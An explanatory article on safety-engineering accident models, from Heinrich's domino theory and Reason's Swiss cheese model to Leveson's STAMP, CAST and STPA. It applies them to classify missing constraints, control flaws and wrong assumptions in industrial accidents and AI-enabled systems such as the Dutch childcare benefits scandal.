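# Accident causation models and the attribution of failures in AI-enabled systems

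## What an accident model does, and why chains of failures explain too little

An accident causation model, or accident model, is a theory of how losses come about. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in a system want to prevent, such as a death, a wrecked spacecraft or a benefit wrongly refused. Safety engineers use accident models to investigate losses, to design systems that prevent them and to judge whether a system is fit for use. The first formal models grew out of factory safety in the 1930s, and engineers later extended them to aircraft, chemical works and nuclear plants. Investigators now also need them for AI-enabled systems, meaning the model, software, hardware, people and organisations together as deployed. When such a system causes harm, its maker, its operator, a regulator and a court may each name a different cause. Some of these differences come from self-interest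 or missing evidence, but some come from disagreement about what counts as a cause.

Few investigators state which accident model they are using, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, from a 2016 course on system safety, tells students that they are using one even if they are unaware of it. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes the models behind accident analysis as "rarely visible or explicitly recognised", and its bulletin calls the result WYLFIWYF, for "What You Look For Is What You Find". According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025), a model's assumptions shape the procedure that analysts follow, which then influences their results. For example, an investigator who thinks accidents begin with careless people will interview the operator first and may never ask to see the maintenance budget.

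### Dominoes, cheese and normal accidents

Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, published the domino model in 1931. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that he had reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. Heinrich described an accident as five dominoes in a row: ancestry and social environment, the fault of a person, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident itself, and the injury. Each knocks over the next, so removing one stops the sequence. An investigator using this model works back from the injury until they find an unsafe act, then asks who committed it. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts, a figure the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) repeats. That figure deserves some suspicion because most of the cases came from plant managers, who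 had an interest in whether the worker or the plant was found at fault. Variants from the 1970s put management at the start of the sequence but still treated an accident as a single chain of events.

The Swiss cheese model comes from the psychologist James Reason. His 1990 paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations by pilots, train drivers or control-room staff, and they do harm immediately. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers or regulators whose effects can lie dormant for a long time. A well-protected system has several layers of defence, so harm needs a path through all of them, which Reason called a "trajectory of opportunity". In the later picture, the layers are slices of cheese and the weaknesses are holes. *The Swiss cheese model of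 safety incidents* (2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random until they happen to line up. An investigator using this model asks why each defence had a hole that day and traces the hole back to someone's earlier decision. Reason supported this approach with an analysis of 180 events at American nuclear plants, in which operators had initiated only about 8% of the root causes. Heinrich's 88% and Reason's 8% come from different industries half a century apart, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of how much the answer depends on how far back the analyst looks.

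Critics of the Swiss cheese picture object that the holes are not independent. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of the gas leak at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people in December 1984. The refrigeration unit, gas scrubber, flare tower, alarms and water curtain were all out of action or inadequate on the same night. Most of these failures had a common cause, because the plant was losing money and its managers had cut the maintenance and operating staff in half. The objection to the picture is fair, but it applies less to Reason's 1990 paper, where he assumes that latent failures start mainly with senior decision makers, whose bad decisions can each cause problems in many places.

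The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the third model after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises it through two properties of a design. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. Perrow held that a system with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called "normal" accidents. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic. An investigator following Perrow spends less time on the operator and more on the design, asking which parts could disturb which others and how much slack there was.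 The investigator also checks whether added safety devices contributed. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept most of this diagnosis but reject its fatalism. They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, or loosen the coupling. In air traffic control, for example, planners divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so that a controller who makes a mistake has time to correct it. This seems right but doesn't fully answer Perrow, because designers choose tight coupling for its efficiency. Dulac and colleagues concede that how much risk to accept for that efficiency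 is partly a moral and political question.

### A reactor in which nothing failed

All these models explain accidents by failure of some kind. Even Perrow was mostly concerned with small failures that combine. An accident at a chemical reactor in England shows why this focus is too narrow. The engineer Trevor Kletz described it in 1982, and Leveson made it a central example in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004).

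The reactor worked in batches. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor to drive the reaction, and the flow of water into a condenser to carry the heat away. It also received signals from sensors around the plant. The programmers' only instruction about faults was that if anything went wrong in the plant, the software should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The software sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as its requirements specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low rate, so the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere.

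An analyst applying the domino model to this accident would look for an unsafe act and find a programmer who had followed instructions. An analyst using the Swiss cheese model could reasonably classify the instruction as a latent failure, but the model would not particularly help them find the missing rule connecting the catalyst to the water. An engineer used to preventing failures would want better or spare components, but a second computer running the same software would also have frozen the valves.

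Reliability and safety are different properties, though people often treat them as one. Reliability is the probability that a component's behaviour will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions. Engineers can measure it for a single valve on a test bench. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. It depends on what the valve connects to, so nobody can establish it for the valve alone. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and arises from how its parts interact. Either property can be present without the other. A chemical plant may make its product very reliably while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. Operators who depart from a written procedure are unreliable by definition, but their departure sometimes prevents an accident.

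There are two kinds of accident to explain. In a component failure accident, one or more parts stop meeting their specification. In a system accident, the loss results from interactions among parts and can happen even when every part meets its specification. The term "system accident" is Perrow's, but this use is wider than his, and Leveson's book switches to "component interaction accident". The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander was another system accident. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal for those legs. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its engineers had been told it should, and shut off the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface.

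In engineering, "failure" means not performing the specified function, and the standard remedies, stronger parts and backup parts, address failure in that sense. In everyday English, the specification failed in both cases. But if the word covers bad specifications, every accident is a failure by definition, and calling it one doesn't help an engineer decide what to do.

### Where the chain stops

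The reactor example also shows that a causal chain has no natural beginning. The reactor overheated because the cooling water was low. The water was low because the computer, following an instruction, held it there. The engineers who gave the instruction had not allowed for the moments after a catalyst charge, and anyone who reviewed their work had missed this too. An investigator can stop at any of these points and call it the root cause. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher on whose work Leveson builds, wrote in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying causes after the fact depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop.

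Leveson lists several reasons why investigators stop where they do. Sometimes they reach a familiar type of event, or a departure from some standard, that feels like an explanation. They may have found the first cause that someone can think of a way to fix. Often they can't trace the causes any further, which tends to happen when they reach a person, because it is hard to backtrack through a person's reasons. They may also stop at a point that is more convenient for the organisation.

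The Indian government blamed the Bhopal disaster on a worker who washed out a pipe without first inserting a safety disc, so that water could reach the tank. But inserting the disc was the maintenance department's job, the maintenance sheet did not mention it, and the company had abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that the cause was sabotage. Whether it was sabotage matters a great deal for liability, but Leveson thinks it matters little for prevention, because the plant was in such a state that something else would have set off a disaster sooner or later. Nobody can test this claim, but a similar leak the year before is some evidence for it.

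The choice of stopping point can lead to deaths because it determines what people fix. In June 1972, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed using techniques he had practised for such an emergency. Federal investigators, and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage, recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and chose a fix meant only to keep handlers from forcing it. In March 1974, a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. The American regulator did not order modifications that removed the hazard until after this crash.

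Investigators also choose the links between events. Before an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its crew asked for clearance to take an approach called Rozo, and a pilot then typed "R" into the flight computer. In that computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes either event, but Leveson lists seven explanations of what links them. These include a pilot in a hurry, an approach chart whose labels did not match the computer's database, and the lack of any worldwide standard for such databases. Each explanation is plausible and would complete the chain, so the choice of just one may reflect the investigator more than the crash.

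Leveson grants that event chains work well for physical breakdowns in fairly simple systems, such as when a tank corrodes, weakens and bursts. They are less useful for explaining why a sensible-looking arrangement of working parts was dangerous.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is the constraint, whereas older models use the event. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under some conditions, and a safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid the hazard, such as "The power must never be on when the access door is open." In STAMP, an accident happens when a system does not adequately enforce its safety constraints. It may start with a broken part, an outside disturbance, or parts that work as specified but interact badly. An analyst who finds a component failure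 must also ask why nothing prevented or contained it.

A constraint needs a controller to enforce it. The controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. It influences the process below it through control actions, such as opening a valve or issuing a work order, and receives feedback on the state of the process. The process model is the controller's representation of that process, held in software or in somebody's head, and it links the feedback to the control actions.

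Leveson takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four conditions that any controller has to meet, and a household thermostat is enough to illustrate them:

1. It must have a goal. The thermostat's goal is a set temperature, say 20 degrees.
2. It must be able to affect the process, which the thermostat does by switching the heating on and off.
3. It must contain a model of the process. The thermostat's model is tiny: the current temperature, the set temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes the one towards the other.
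4. It must be able to find out the state of the process, here through a temperature sensor.

The sensor keeps updating the thermostat's process model, and the thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature in the model is below 20 degrees and off when it reaches 20. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the sensor correctly measures the warm air around it and the model holds 24 degrees, so the heating stays off and the pipes at the far end of the house freeze. The sensor, the switch and the boiler would all pass inspection; the pipes froze because the process model no longer matched the house.

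People also act on process models. In 1987, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge assuming that the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. The ship capsized and 193 people died. Leveson treats this as the same kind of mismatch as in the Mars lander's software. The comparison is useful because it moves attention from the captain's character to the missing light.

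The householder in turn controls the thermostat, choosing the setting and noticing when the room is cold. Loops stacked in this way form a control structure, a hierarchy of controllers linked by commands and feedback. Leveson's general version runs from the legislature through regulators, company management and operating staff down to the automated controller and the physical process. Constraints pass down the hierarchy as laws, standards and work instructions, and feedback returns as audits, incident reports and, in the worst case, accidents. Development and operation each have their own hierarchy, and the two have to communicate. For instance, an aircraft manufacturer must tell airlines what it assumed about operating conditions when it judged the aircraft safe.

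In these terms, the reactor's computer was a controller, its valve settings were control actions and the sensor signals were feedback. The computer had no constraint tying the catalyst to the cooling. Leveson's proposed constraint is that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must always open the water valve first. This sounds right but, read literally, might still have been too weak, because some water was flowing on the day of the accident, only too slowly. A working version would also have to set a flow rate.

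STAMP does not solve the stopping problem either, because someone must still decide how far up the control structure to go. It does at least show the analyst where to look before stopping, and Leveson derives a classification of accident factors from the parts of the control loop.

Software makes system accidents more common because it does not wear out or break. It carries out its design, so when it contributes to a loss, it has usually done what its engineers intended. It also frees designers from the physical limits that used to keep machines simple enough to understand. Leveson calls this freedom the "curse of flexibility". She traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the two decades before her book to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Her data for this claim are limited to a study of 387 software errors found in testing on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft.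 Most of the safety-related errors came from wrong requirements or misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

The reactor's programmers had a written rule that somebody could have read and questioned. In machine learning, developers supply examples and a score to improve, and often nobody writes down what the model should do in a particular situation. If no requirement is stated or assumed, any behaviour is acceptable, so nothing the model does counts as a failure in the engineer's sense. An image classifier that its developers accept at 98% accuracy still meets its specification when it misclassifies an image, and whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the rest of the system.

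## How STAMP classifies the causes of an accident

Leveson derived her classification by examining how each part of the control loop could contribute to a loss. The controller may give a wrong command, or none. The people or machinery below may carry out a good command badly. The controller may also learn too little, or too late, about the result. Every level of a control structure consists of such loops, so the same classification applies to a valve controller and a government ministry, although its headings mean different things at different levels. For example, a "control algorithm" is a program in a valve controller and an office procedure in a ministry.

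### The 2004 list

This is the list from her 2004 paper, with the wording slightly simplified:

- 1 Inadequate enforcement of constraints
  - 1.1 Unidentified hazards
  - 1.2 Inappropriate, ineffective or missing control actions for identified hazards
    - 1.2.1 Control algorithm does not enforce the constraints
      - flaw in its creation
      - process changed without a matching change in the algorithm
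      - incorrect modification or adaptation
    - 1.2.2 Process model inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect
      - flaw in its creation
      - flaw in how it is updated
      - time lags and measurement inaccuracies not allowed for
    - 1.2.3 Inadequate coordination among controllers and decision makers
- 2 Inadequate execution of control actions
  - 2.1 Communication flaw
  - 2.2 Inadequate actuator operation
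  - 2.3 Time lag
- 3 Inadequate or missing feedback
  - 3.1 Not provided in the system design
  - 3.2 Communication flaw
  - 3.3 Time lag
  - 3.4 Inadequate sensor operation

Line 1.1 differs from the other lines because it covers hazards that nobody identified. Nobody wrote a constraint against such a hazard, so an inspector who compares the equipment with its requirements will find nothing wrong.

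An algorithm (1.2.1) can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The psychologist Jacques Leplat used the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without matching changes in other parts. The Ariane 5's engineers kept the Ariane 4's inertial reference software even though the new rocket flew a different trajectory, and the rocket was lost on its first launch. Human procedures change too, usually less visibly, as workers find quicker ways to do a job.

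Leveson thinks that accidents, and system accidents in particular, most often come from a process model that does not match the process (1.2.2). She supports this with examples rather than a count. In one, flight software had no record that the aircraft was on the ground, so it raised the landing gear. Some mismatches last only a moment. For example, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, estimates the distance to another aircraft from a radio message's round-trip time, and this estimate may be slightly out of date.

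Coordination problems (1.2.3) arise in boundary areas and overlap areas. In a boundary area, two controllers run neighbouring processes and it is unclear who is responsible for the border between them. Leplat described a steelworks where a signal told transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal broke, the transport and furnace departments each waited for the other to fix it. In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same process. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed conflicting instructions from the ground controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

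The second branch covers commands that were correct when the controller issued them but were then poorly communicated or carried out. These failures can be organizational as well as mechanical. Leveson says a common flaw in development is that safety engineers work out the necessary constraints but communicate them poorly to the designers and testers.

For the third branch, she cites accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and their panel wrongly indicated that it had. Everything on the panel worked, but the indicator was wired to register only that power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved.

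STAMP's list of accident causes includes no component failures other than those of actuators and sensors, because in Leveson's view poor design, manufacturing or maintenance allows components to fail.

### What the book changed

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson kept most of this material but grouped it differently. The first heading is now the controller's operation, which covers the algorithm, the process model and a new item, wrong or missing inputs from the controller above. Feedback no longer has its own branch and is listed as one of the reasons a process model goes wrong. The second heading covers actuators and the controlled process, and now includes component failures by name, along with outside disturbances and missing supplies such as power. Coordination, which was three levels down in 2004, is the third heading. Leveson added that context also shapes human controllers' decisions,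 but thought it premature to classify how.

The book also separates what a controller did from why. In any accident, at least one of these happened at some level: a controller did not give a necessary command, gave it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon, gave an unsafe command, or gave a proper command that the level below did not follow. The analyst first establishes which of these happened, then examines each part of the control loop for the reasons.

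The new arrangement is easier to use with a diagram because each heading corresponds to a place on the loop. However, it no longer lists "unidentified hazards" separately. If nobody thought of the hazard, an analyst now has to record this as a bad algorithm, a bad process model or a missing input from above. This is a disadvantage for AI-enabled systems, since developers often leave the requirement unwritten.

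### Three categories and three questions

Leveson titles both versions a classification of "control flaws leading to hazards", so for her every line on the list is a control flaw. That is too broad when a manufacturer and a regulator disagree about what kind of mistake somebody made. Her list can be condensed into three categories, with "control flaw" kept for one of them:

| Category | Meaning | Lines of the 2004 list | Example |
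|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Nobody identified the needed constraint, or somebody stated it too weakly to prevent the loss | 1.1, and the cases in 1.2.1 where the designers' rule was too weak | The batch reactor, whose software had no rule tying catalyst to cooling water |
| Control flaw | A constraint existed, but commands, execution, feedback or coordination failed to enforce it | The rest of 1.2.1 and 1.2.2, apart from the cases below; 1.2.3; all of 2 and 3 | The steelworks signal that neither department repaired |
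| Wrong environmental assumption | A belief about operating conditions was false or became false | No single line; mostly the changed process in 1.2.1 and the creation flaws in 1.2.2 | Pacemakers used in children |

Leveson gives the example of a pacemaker whose original safety analysis assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, so the controls based on that analysis had to be reassessed.

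The first two categories have support in Leveson's 2004 text, where she wrote that unsafe behaviour results either from a missing or inadequate constraint or from inadequate enforcement of one. The third spans more than one item on her list, and she discusses the pacemaker under control algorithms. It deserves a separate category because the remedy is different. A better algorithm would not have helped for long if nobody was checking who received the devices, and the people who could have noticed the change were in clinics, not at the manufacturer.

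An analyst can sort a cause by asking three questions about each controller:

1. Was the needed constraint stated? The analyst looks in requirements, standards, work instructions and laws. If there is nothing there, or if a controller could have obeyed the rule to the letter and still caused the loss, the constraint was missing.
2. Did the loop enforce it? If the constraint was adequate and something violated it anyway, there was a control flaw. The analyst then checks commands, execution, feedback and coordination to find where.
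3. Were conditions those assumed? The analyst lists what the designers and operators took for granted about users, surroundings, inputs and neighbouring equipment, and compares it with the day of the loss.

Investigators should ask all three questions even when the first has a clear answer. The answer to the third often explains the first, because people don't write rules against things they believe cannot happen.

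For the first question, a rule as general as "operate safely" should not count as a constraint. Almost every organisation has such a rule, and the loss would have been prevented if everyone had obeyed it, so counting it would mean that no constraints are missing and every accident is somebody's failure to comply. A reasonable test is whether the controller could have told, with the information available at the time, whether it was meeting the rule. Even with this test, two competent people may classify the same facts differently.

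### One explosion in all three categories

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting the plant after a brief shutdown to replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor. The procedure was to warm the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. Meanwhile the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Although none of the protective equipment had failed, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

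The plant's designers and operators all made a wrong assumption about operating conditions when they believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had found no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

Two constraints were missing. The automated control system had no function to stop the process when temperature and pressure reached unsafe levels, and the work instructions left out the nitrogen flow because their writers did not think it was critical.

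At the management level, the constraints were documented but not effectively enforced. The plant's safety report stated what qualifications start-up operators needed, but managers assigned people who lacked them. Shell also had procedures for assessing the risks of a change, but staff did not follow them effectively. These are control flaws, as is the shortage of temperature sensors that let hot spots in the reactor go undetected. Above the company, Dutch inspectors checked each year that it had documented its procedures, but made only a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

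One accident can have causes in all three categories because every controller has its own constraints to enforce, and higher controllers must also ensure that lower ones have adequate rules. The gap in the work instructions was a missing constraint for the operators who followed them. For the managers, it was a control flaw, because the operators had written the instructions without the necessary experience and no safety expert had reviewed them. Attributing a failure therefore requires naming the controller as well as the category, since two parties who seem to contradict each other may both be right about different levels.

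A cause in one category can also lead to a cause in another. For example, the plant may well have had no emergency stop because everyone thought a runaway reaction was impossible, though Leveson notes that the official accident report gives no reason for the omission.

### CAST, step by step

CAST, the accident-analysis method based on STAMP, produces findings like these. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's 2019 handbook, gives five steps.

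The analyst first uses the records and physical evidence to draw a boundary around the system and state the loss, the hazard behind it and the constraint that should have prevented the hazard. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on CAST do this for a Comair airliner that crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The loss is death, injury or destruction of the aircraft. The hazard is runway incursions and operations on the wrong runway or taxiway. The constraint is that the safety control structure must prevent them. This is deliberately worded to make prevention the job of the whole structure, so the investigation can't end with the pilots. In this first step, the analyst also sets out the events without conclusions or blame, examines how the equipment behaved and draws up a list of questions. At Moerdijk, one question would be why the outlet to the flare stayed closed while the pressure rose.

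In the second step, the analyst works out who or what was supposed to enforce the constraint and prevent the hazard. The analyst then diagrams the control structure for that type of hazard, showing each controller's responsibilities, commands and feedback. Leveson's diagram for Moerdijk runs from the reactor and its safety equipment, through the automated controls and the operators, to Shell's management and the Dutch regulators.

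In the third step, the analyst goes through the diagram one controller at a time and records how each contributed to the loss, what was wrong with its process model and in what context it acted. The Moerdijk operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, because they thought it was warming too slowly, and they did not respond to alarms or use the manual trip switches. They had no training in starting up the plant, they expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The step should explain why each controller's actions seemed right at the time. Ecosyste.ms lists the phrases "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs of hindsight bias. The step should also raise more questions, many of which will concern the level above, such as why managers gave the job to untrained people.

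In the fourth step, the analyst uses the separate explanations to look for factors that affect the whole structure rather than a single controller: communication, safety culture, economic pressure, changes over time, and the system the organisation uses to store and share safety information. The changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Leveson asks whether that information was missing from Shell's safety records, or was there but the Moerdijk designers did not look.

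The last step turns these findings into recommendations. Each recommendation needs someone responsible for carrying it out and feedback on whether it worked. For example, Leveson suggests routinely checking for changes in the catalyst, which would have shown the company that an old assumption no longer held.

A CAST analysis often ends with unanswered questions. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, written as part of a benchmarking exercise for a European Union bureau on major accidents, re-examines a case that the Dutch Safety Board had already investigated. Leveson praises the Board's report but has to guess at some of management's reasons because the investigators had not asked about them. She argues that they would have asked if they had taken a control view from the beginning. This is plausible, but a second look at a finished investigation tends to raise new questions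 whatever the method.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

STPA applies the same model before anything has gone wrong. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could lead to a hazard, and then looks for scenarios in which a controller would give them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". They allow four types, and illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

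1. Not giving the command leads to a hazard. The brakes do not come on during the landing roll, although the crew has armed them.
2. Giving the command leads to a hazard. The brakes come on during a normal take-off. This type also covers braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too long after touchdown.
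4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The context has to be the true state of the world, as in "The system brakes during a normal take-off." The entry "The system brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause, and an analyst who writes it may overlook the other causes. Analysts should include an entry even when a backup exists. Pilots can override the automatic brakes, but in the worst case they may not do it in time.

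Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". The claim is easy to accept, since a command is either absent or present, and if it is present, only its content, timing or duration can be wrong. The completeness does not extend to the contexts, which the analyst still has to think of. STPA treats a command that the level below ignores as one of the scenarios in its last step, not as a fifth type.

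The best evidence for STPA that Leveson cites in her 2026 paper is a comparison on a fertiliser plant. One expert team had used HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers ask what would happen if each flow, pressure or other condition departed from its intended value, and produced 436 actions. After the plant went into operation, it had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP study had missed a contributing cause, a gas supply that needed to shut off when another unit tripped. A second team, which knew nothing of the fire, then applied STPA to the original design information and found the problem with less than half the people and time. This is a fair test of whether STPA can find something that a good team missed, but it covers only one plant and one incident, and Leveson says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

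If a system had an STPA before its accident, the investigator can compare the analysis with what happened. Ecosyste.ms gives three reasons why the analysis might not have prevented the loss. The analysts may have missed the scenario, they may have found it but no one put an effective control in place, or the system or its surroundings may have changed since. These reasons correspond closely to the categories of missing constraint, control flaw and wrong environmental assumption, which is some evidence that the categories aren't arbitrary.

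### Where a learned model fits

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. The most basic lesson, which extends her point about the valve, is that nobody can make an AI-enabled system safe by working on the model alone. Dobbe treats the AI as a controller, which may share the work with a person, and asks whether it meets Ashby's four conditions, counting the safety constraints as part of its goal. Dobbe calls the description of all four conditions a "process model", but Leveson uses the term only for the third, the controller's model of what it controls.

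Dobbe's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The country's data protection agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. In Dobbe's analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, had no representation of how those decisions affected families, and had no safeguards. This division is useful, but it treats several controllers as one. A program that ranks claims has no obvious place to store the fact that a family is about to lose its home. The officials and legislators above it could include that fact in their own understanding of the scheme, and their process models were arguably the ones that mattered. The analyst has to place each element in the control structure to determine who should have known what.

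The learned model is the lowest controller if its output takes effect directly, for example by stopping a payment. Often it only gives advice. Leveson argued in 2004 that software that informs a decision controls the process indirectly, so it needs an accurate process model as much as software that opens a valve does. She rejected the argument, which the model's maker may still make, that such software is not safety-critical because a person decides. Machine learning differs from earlier software in that training produces the control algorithm and much of the process model together, in one set of numbers, so an investigator can't simply read the rule in one document and the assumption in another.

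Training data is harder to place. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. A controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with some authority over what lies below it. Data has no goals or authority, so it is not a controller, however much it affects the result. It is better thought of as something that passes through the channels between controllers. During development it passes down from the developer to the model, and partly serves the purpose of a written requirement in ordinary software. In operation it can pass back up as a record of what happened.

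Dobbe's example of predictive policing involves both directions. Police use a model's forecasts to decide where to patrol, and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The arrests then become data for retraining the model. In the terms of the 2004 list, this is inadequate feedback, because the arrest records are supposed to measure crime but partly measure where the police went. Dobbe does not say where training data belongs in a control structure, but treating it as feedback seems the most natural reading of the example.

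The developer is a controller in the development hierarchy. Its commands include the choice of data, the training objective, and the decision to release. Its feedback comes from tests and, if a channel exists, from reports of problems after release. It needs a process model of how the learned model behaves and of where people will use it, and the second is likely to be weaker. There may also be several developers. Dobbe points out that AI products often depend on cloud platforms and bundled services run by other companies, which creates boundary areas like the one between the steelworks departments.

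In Leveson's standard diagram, the user supervises the automated controller and needs to understand both the process and the automation. But for TCAS, she describes the pilot as the actuator, the part that carries out the system's advice, though the pilot may not respond. A benefits official who receives a risk score could be in either position, and the job title is not enough to tell which. An official who has the time, information and authority to reject the score is a supervisor, so passing on a bad score is a flaw in the official's own control. The system's maker has an obvious interest in describing the official this way. An official without that time, information and authority is closer to an actuator, and the analyst should look instead at whoever designed the job.

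The people the system makes decisions about are part of the controlled process, but they can also supply feedback. A family that appeals against a false accusation gives the authorities information that no sensor would provide. Dobbe adds slower channels, such as audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, which are meant to correct the design and the rules rather than a single decision. These channels work only if people use them, and Dobbe notes that staff stop reporting problems when nobody follows up or when they fear that the information will be used against them.

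Dobbe admits that this is harder to apply to AI than to a chemical plant, because flexible software makes good process models and control structures hard to write down, and warns that such modelling will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". This problem is practical as well as political, because CAST and STPA both begin with a list of losses that somebody has to choose. If the only loss on the list is public money paid to fraudsters, a system that falsely accuses thousands of families violates no constraint.

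## Missing constraints: when the system did what it was built to do

A controller is missing a safety constraint when the loss would have happened even if the controller had obeyed every rule it had, but an additional rule would have prevented it. The additional rule counts only if the controller could have told at the time whether it was following that rule.

Constraints can be missing for different reasons, which need different repairs. Sometimes nobody identified the hazard, as with the batch reactor, and a better hazard analysis might have helped. In other cases somebody knew the constraint, but managers didn't pass it on to the designers, which is a control flaw at the management level. A new hazard analysis would then only rediscover what a colleague already knew. The designers may also have had a written constraint that was too weak, as Leveson's proposed rule for the reactor might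 have been. Weak constraints are easy to overlook because an auditor who checks only whether a rule exists will find one.

An investigator needs records to tell these cases apart. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, calls the necessary property traceability, meaning that people can follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision behind it. Software tools save every version of the code automatically, but developers record their decisions about changing requirements haphazardly, if at all. An investigator can therefore often show that a rule is absent from the code, but not whether anybody ever thought of it.

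### Bugs, training objectives and ISO 21448

A software bug is a failure of the code to do what its designers required. Intel's FDIV bug, for example, made a processor give wrong answers to some divisions, which violated its existing requirements. Kroll and colleagues note that complete testing would have revealed it. Testing is much less likely to reveal a missing constraint, because engineers usually derive their tests from the requirements. To tell a bug from a missing constraint, an investigator can ask whether the loss would still have happened if the code had matched its written requirements exactly. If so, a bug does not explain the loss.

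Choosing a bad training objective, the score that training is meant to improve, is a different mistake from leaving out a constraint. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that American health services used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of past treatment to stand in for how ill somebody was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been explicitly worried about bias. The objective was wrong even if the model predicted costs well. Arguably, the model also lacked a constraint that equally ill patients should not get different scores depending on their race. Testing for that before release could have kept the model out of use, whatever its objective. Training can trade one desirable thing for another, but a constraint has to hold even if that lowers the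 score. Developers who choose a reasonable objective may therefore still need constraints.

The car industry uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for something close to missing constraints. The term appears in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), an International Organization for Standardization standard for vehicles that can be dangerous without anything breaking. The standard defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These are insufficiencies in the specification of the whole vehicle or its electrical and electronic elements, or in the performance of those elements.

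An insufficiency of specification is narrower than a missing constraint because it concerns only the vehicle and its electronics. A company's lack of a rule about when to take its fleet off the road can be a missing constraint, but it is not a gap in a car's specification. A performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's inability to detect objects under the bumper, usually belongs with control flaws because it deprives the controller of feedback. The standard's criterion of unreasonable risk is also a matter of degree, while a constraint either holds or doesn't.

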